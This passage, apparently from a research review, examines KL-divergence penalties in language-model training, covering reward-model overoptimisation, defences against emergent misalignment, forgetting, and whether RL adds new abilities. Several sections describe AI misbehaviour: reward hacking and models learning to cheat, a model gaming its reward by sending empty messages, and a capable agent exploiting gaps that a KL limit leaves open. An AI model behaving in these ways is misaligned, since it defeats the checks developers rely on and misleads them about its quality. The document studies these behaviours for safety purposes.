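| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Applying the penalty to states accounted for most of the improvement in the insulin pump task, where penalties on actions gave none. Replacing KL with chi-squared helped less, except in the small tomato-watering game. For the chatbot, chi-squared's lead over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. The choice of what to count as a state also matters, since a chi-squared penalty on states without actions scored only −2.18 in the traffic simulation.

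These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice, because the researchers chose each method's penalty strength using the true reward, which developers don't have. The distance is also an estimate, made by a second network that learns to tell the two policies' states apart. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL measured over states is still vulnerable to heavy tails.

### What a stricter distance gives up

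*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a person and an AI that can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. An AI that imitates this method almost never completes a puzzle. If this imitator is the reference, a cap on the probability ratio between the AI and the reference keeps the AI from solving puzzles it could easily solve. A Rényi divergence of lower order lets the AI solve them, but gives little assurance that it does so in a human way.

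The table shows the highest probability that each of the three limits allows for an event with the stated probability under ρ. Each limit is just loose enough to let a policy always choose from the best 1% of ρ's outputs.

| Limit | Event with probability one in a million | Event with probability 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 nats | 38% | 92% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 99 | 1% | 71% |
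| Probability ratio of 100 | 0.01% | 50% |

The ratio cap is the best of the three limits if the one-in-a-million event is a disaster, but the worst if it is a solved puzzle. Developers have only the reward to tell these cases apart, and they wanted a limit because they don't fully trust the reward.

The last column shows what happens when the reference is wrong, for example when the bookkeeper's imitator has a 0.5% probability of deleting the ledger. A policy can then delete the ledger half the time even under the strictest of these limits.

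## What KL penalties do in trained language models

Theorems about KL penalties usually assume that training computes the divergence exactly and reaches the optimum. In practice, training estimates the divergence from sampled text and often stops well short of the optimum, so only experiments can show whether a penalty improves the finished model or just slows its departure from the reference.

### How a training program applies the penalty

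The simplest method subtracts λ · log(π/ρ) from the reward of each sampled text. If the policy π answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the reference model ρ answers "yes" 90% of the time, the log ratio is −0.59 for a sampled "yes" and 1.61 for a sampled "no". The KL divergence is the average of these two values, 0.51 nats.

A program can instead use ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π), which is 0.21 for "yes" and 0.81 for "no". The average is again 0.51, but the estimate is never negative and, in this example, varies less from sample to sample.

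The penalty can also go in the loss, the quantity that training lowers directly, and there the choice of estimate matters much more. When the program works out how to adjust the model's parameters, it treats the sampled texts as fixed. The slopes of the two estimates are then

slope of log(π/ρ) = slope of log π

slope of ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π) = (1 − ρ/π) · slope of log π

The gradient of log π averages to zero over samples from π because probabilities sum to one, so the first estimate has no effect on average. The second acts as a penalty on KL(ρ||π) instead of the intended KL(π||ρ).

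Suppose the reference model ρ deletes the bookkeeper's ledger once in a million times, and the trained model π deletes it half the time. KL(π||ρ) is then 6.2 nats, and it would be 13.1 nats if ρ deleted the ledger once in a trillion times. KL(ρ||π) is 0.69 nats in both cases, so a developer who puts KL(ρ||π) in the loss loses most of the protection against rare actions.

In supervised fine-tuning, the program can compute the KL divergence from the reference model exactly at each token, over the whole vocabulary. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) added this divergence as a penalty to the ordinary next-token loss in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The penalty requires one extra pass through the reference model for each example. If training changes only a small set of added weights, the program can switch them off to recover the reference model,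 so it doesn't need a second copy. The penalty applies only to the situations in the training examples.

Some developers keep the reference fixed. If they instead replace it periodically with the latest policy, the penalty limits only how fast the model changes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, already limits this by discouraging large departures from a recent version of the policy.

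### Training without a penalty

Training language models for reward can work without a KL penalty, although in 2024 *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* described all the leading language models as KL-regularised. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained language models on maths, chemistry and tool use with no KL penalty. Kaczér and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero by default when they trained a model on school maths. In a 2022 study of overoptimisation, three researchers at OpenAI used no KL penalty in most of their runs.

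Some researchers still use a KL penalty. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026) tried six values of the penalty coefficient λ between 0 and 0.2 on two small models that summarise online posts, and chose 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other. These values mean little outside that project, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

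These projects show that the penalty is optional, so some models may be trained for reward without it. They all used fairly small models, so we can't infer from them how many companies have dropped the penalty for their largest models.

The case for a KL penalty is weaker when a program can check the answers. Ziegler and colleagues used one partly to keep the policy within the range where their learned reward model was valid. A program that compares a final answer with the correct number isn't limited to such a range. It can still reward a lucky guess or a cheat, but keeping the policy close to the reference doesn't make the check more accurate. The penalty also takes extra computation and can stop a model from learning unusual tasks.

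### How true quality rises and falls

Human judgements are too expensive for researchers to measure overoptimisation at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

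With d as the square root of KL(π||ρ), two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α measures how fast quality rises at first, β measures how strongly overoptimisation reduces it, and R is zero for the original model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the divergence. The second returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

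Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so quality fell less. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, because with fewer they were hardly better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxies would never make true quality fall, so the fall shows that the proxies had other kinds of error too. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to mistakes the proxies made on answers unlike those in their training data.

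Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. Increasing it raised the proxy reward that the policy could reach at a given divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. Training settled at a smaller divergence, much as it would with early stopping. This suggests that a penalty slows drift but doesn't make a given amount of drift more useful. The researchers warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

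*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's preferences. Penalising long answers changed the relation between divergence and quality, but it didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. These methods have no separate reward model, so overoptimisation can happen without one.

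A better remedy may be to collect new judgements as the policy changes. If developers divide the same total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gold reward of β · d · log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add across stages, and it can't hold for very large k.

### Setting the budget by the amount of data

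Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how their curves depend on the number of comparisons, M. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget K, whichever is smaller.

Their model treats the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. Any policy's average improvement is then at most

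σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

One part of the limit holds because a policy within K nats of the reference can't raise the average of a normally distributed reward by more than σ · √(2K). The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about the other answers, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2pM, which is roughly σ · √(2 log(2pM)) above the average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that comes within a constant factor of the limit, even if the judgements are noisy.

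The KL budget K should grow with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more nats. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the limit on K is about 6.4 nats, and raising K beyond that can't improve the best achievable result.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and collected up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 varied prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. This strongly supports the shape of the curve, though a gold model is a stand-in for people.

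Developers can use the rule to find where useful improvement ends, but stopping there isn't necessarily safe. A policy within 6.4 nats of its reference could still cause a disaster 34% of the time, even if the reference causes it only one time in a billion. A disaster that rare barely affects average reward, so a budget chosen to maximise average reward can't be expected to prevent it.

### Changing direction as well as distance

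If a penalty only controls how far the policy moves, developers need another way to control the direction. Ono and colleagues start from how reinforcement learning uses the reward. Their baseline method, Dr.GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. It makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the reward model gets the sign of a bad answer's advantage wrong, training reinforces that answer.

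Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum of numerical features of the answer. For an answer with advantage A, whose features lie a distance h from the group's average, the smallest change in the weights that would flip the sign is

Δ = |A|/h

Training then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose ε = 0.5 and two answers both have an advantage of 2. The answer with h = 1 has a Δ of 2 and keeps 75% of its advantage. The more unusual answer, with h = 10, has a Δ of 0.2 and a multiplier of −1.5, so training makes it less likely. An unusual answer therefore needs a larger advantage before training reinforces it.

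The table gives the percentage of answers that a gold judge preferred to reference answers.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

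On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made both models worse, even with a KL penalty. SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was small or had little data.

For the smallest summariser, Ono and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At λ = 0.001, neither SignCert-PO nor Dr.GRPO prevented true quality from collapsing. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO with the same penalty. Stronger penalties kept Dr.GRPO closer to its reference, but its best result in the sweep was still below SignCert-PO's. Stopping Dr.GRPO early wouldn't have matched SignCert-PO either. With λ = 0.01, Dr.GRPO's true quality peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, and that peak was below SignCert-PO's final result.

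This improves the final outcome as well as slowing drift, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty alone works like early stopping. The comparison somewhat overstates how well all the methods perform, because the researchers used the gold judge to choose the methods' settings. Better data can also provide much of the same benefit. When the researchers retrained the reward model on the policy's current answers, Dr.GRPO's score on the first task rose from 21.0% to 57.6%.

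The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so if 100 nats is the total KL divergence for a summary, the policy departed from its reference by nearly 2 nats per token and was still improving. A KL limit of 100 nats places no meaningful bound on the probability of rare events. A penalty can therefore help with ordinary overoptimisation even when it is too weak to protect against disasters.

### Choosing more carefully from the same samples

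In best-of-N sampling, the limit on KL divergence from the reference model depends only on N, not on the score used to select the output. With N = 512, the divergence is at most 5.2 nats, whether the score is good or terrible. This makes it easier to distinguish how far the outputs shift from whether they improve.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network's error is larger on answers unlike those it was trained on, so it roughly measures how far to distrust the reward model. They subtracted a multiple of this error from each answer's reward and picked the answer with the highest result.

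The predictor was trained only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but was also tested on harder maths and on a varied set of reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, both in per cent.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus error | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
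| Harder maths | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On the varied tasks, with a KL divergence of at most 5.2 nats, accuracy fell to 1.7% with one score and stayed at 22.1% with another. We can therefore infer very little from the KL divergence about how good the selected answers are.

The last column also shows that picking the most ordinary answer, without using the reward, beat the combined score on two of the three sets. The reward model was probably inaccurate on those problems, so the experiment shows that caution limits the damage from a bad reward more clearly than it shows how to use a good one. The method did need the reward model's features, since predicting a random network's features helped much less.

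Yu and colleagues consider limits on the whole distribution too conservative because they treat all departures alike, even when an unusual answer is better. Their own method has a similar flaw when an excellent answer looks unlike the training examples, but it evaluates each answer separately, so one with a large enough reward can still be favoured.

### A KL penalty against emergent misalignment

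In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could produce such a model by accident. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty toward the original model prevents emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on flawed code or on subtly harmful advice, with and without a KL penalty weighted at λ = 0.1.

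They also tried mixing in 5% good examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, first to general questions and then to questions like those in the training data.

| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL | General: good examples | Same subject: no defence | Same subject: KL | Same subject: good examples |
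|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the broad misalignment in every case and made the answers more coherent. But the model learned less from the training data. The researchers want a customer's model to be able to learn even an odd task, and they used the narrow bad behaviour as an example of such a task. The well-chosen examples preserved the narrow behaviour while reducing broad misalignment even further.

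The KL penalty reduced broad misalignment much more than narrow misalignment, so it does more than halve both. But part of its effect is that the model learns less. A fairer comparison would stop unpenalised training once the model had learned as little as the penalised one, then measure its broad misalignment.

The KL penalty hindered learning much more on some harmless tasks than on others. In one task, Kaczér and colleagues swapped the meanings of arithmetic signs, so that a plus might mean "multiply", and asked the model to simplify expressions. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The original model almost never gives the right answer under the new rules, so every correct answer is a large departure from its behaviour.

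A model can still gain new knowledge under a KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero. After training, it scored 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. In reinforcement learning on school maths, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with it. The penalty mainly interfered with a task that required the model to contradict something it had already learned.

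Most of these results come from single training runs, and the misalignment tests all used supervised examples. Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that broad misalignment soon appears if training continues without the penalty, so the defence may not last through later fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning could behave differently. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* replicated Anthropic's work on models that learn to cheat, using openly available models and tools. The models cheated consistently, but only some tests showed serious broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* attributes this replication to Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, who used Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS models on programming problems. If cheating can occur without broad misalignment, a penalty that prevents one may not prevent the other.

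### New skills or better use of old ones

A common objection to all these limits is that a system held close to human behaviour can't do anything people can't. Researchers have studied the related question of whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

The usual test is pass@k, the probability of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

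pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Training that raises its success rate per attempt to 50% makes the model far more useful, but the base model could already find the answer with enough attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base and trained models from several families in this way and concluded that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models. Because reward maximisation tends to reduce variety, training could even leave a model unable to solve some problems that its base model occasionally solved.

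*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training often stays within the base model's range, but disputes that it has to. In standard training, the model learns only from its own samples. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. Ordering problems in a curriculum, so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones, could get around this.

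For example, suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem about six times in a million, so a thousand attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 80%, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. Measured by pass@1,000, the model would appear to have gained a new ability.

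The divergence for all ten steps is only about 5.3 nats, so a problem can lie outside the base model's practical range and still be well within a moderate KL budget. In this example, training never samples a success to learn from, so removing the KL penalty wouldn't help.

This weakens the objection considerably. A policy near its reference can reliably do what the reference does once in 100,000 attempts. That may include things no individual person can do, since the reference has learned from many people. The objection still holds for behaviour that the reference is astronomically unlikely to produce, and the swapped arithmetic signs show that such behaviour can be quite simple.

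### Small divergence and less forgetting

Training a model on a new task often damages its other skills. Staying close to the original model seems to limit this damage, and reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained the same models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, using dozens of settings for each. When models trained by the two methods did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

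In one study, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted how much the trained model forgot. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with pictures of digits, and 71% in language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the 96% figure, which was not measured on language models.

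The digit experiment also tested the explanation. The network had to label each picture with any digit of the same parity, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers trained the network by supervised learning on the correct labels closest to its existing answers, it forgot even less than under reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the distribution the network ends up with than on the training method.

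Reinforcement learning might stay close to the original model. If a model already answers correctly a quarter of the time, it can become perfect by dropping its wrong answers and keeping its right ones in their old proportions. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. If supervised training instead teaches the model to always give one particular correct answer that originally had a probability of 0.1%, the divergence is 6.9 nats. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights the model's own samples.

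*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples rather than to a KL penalty. Models also forgot much less during supervised training when the researchers generated new examples from the model at every epoch (a full pass through the data). Examples generated only once, from the original model, weren't enough to achieve this.

These results support keeping the divergence small to preserve ordinary skills, but they are weaker evidence about safety than they may seem. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(ρ||π), which is suited to measuring forgetting but would barely increase if a model kept nearly all its old behaviour and added a dangerous action.

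### Agents that could exploit the gap

None of these experiments tests the most serious objection to KL limits, that a capable agent could find behaviour that the reference model allows but the demonstrator would never produce. The outputs were mostly summaries, answers to questions and short pieces of reasoning. Gao and colleagues say their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and advise caution in extending their curves to models that are. The Mixtral teacher that learned to send empty messages comes closest to testing the objection, but its conversations were short and its strategy was very simple.

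A proper test would need long tasks, an agent that can recognise situations new to the reference model, and a demonstrator whose true probabilities the researchers know. Because real people's probabilities are unknown, researchers could write a demonstrator program that never takes certain actions, train an imitator on its records, and then train a strong agent for reward within a fixed KL budget of the imitator. They could count how often the agent took the forbidden actions and check whether it saved its KL budget for situations where the imitator was least sure. No published experiment has done this with an agent capable enough to look for differences between the imitator and the demonstrator.
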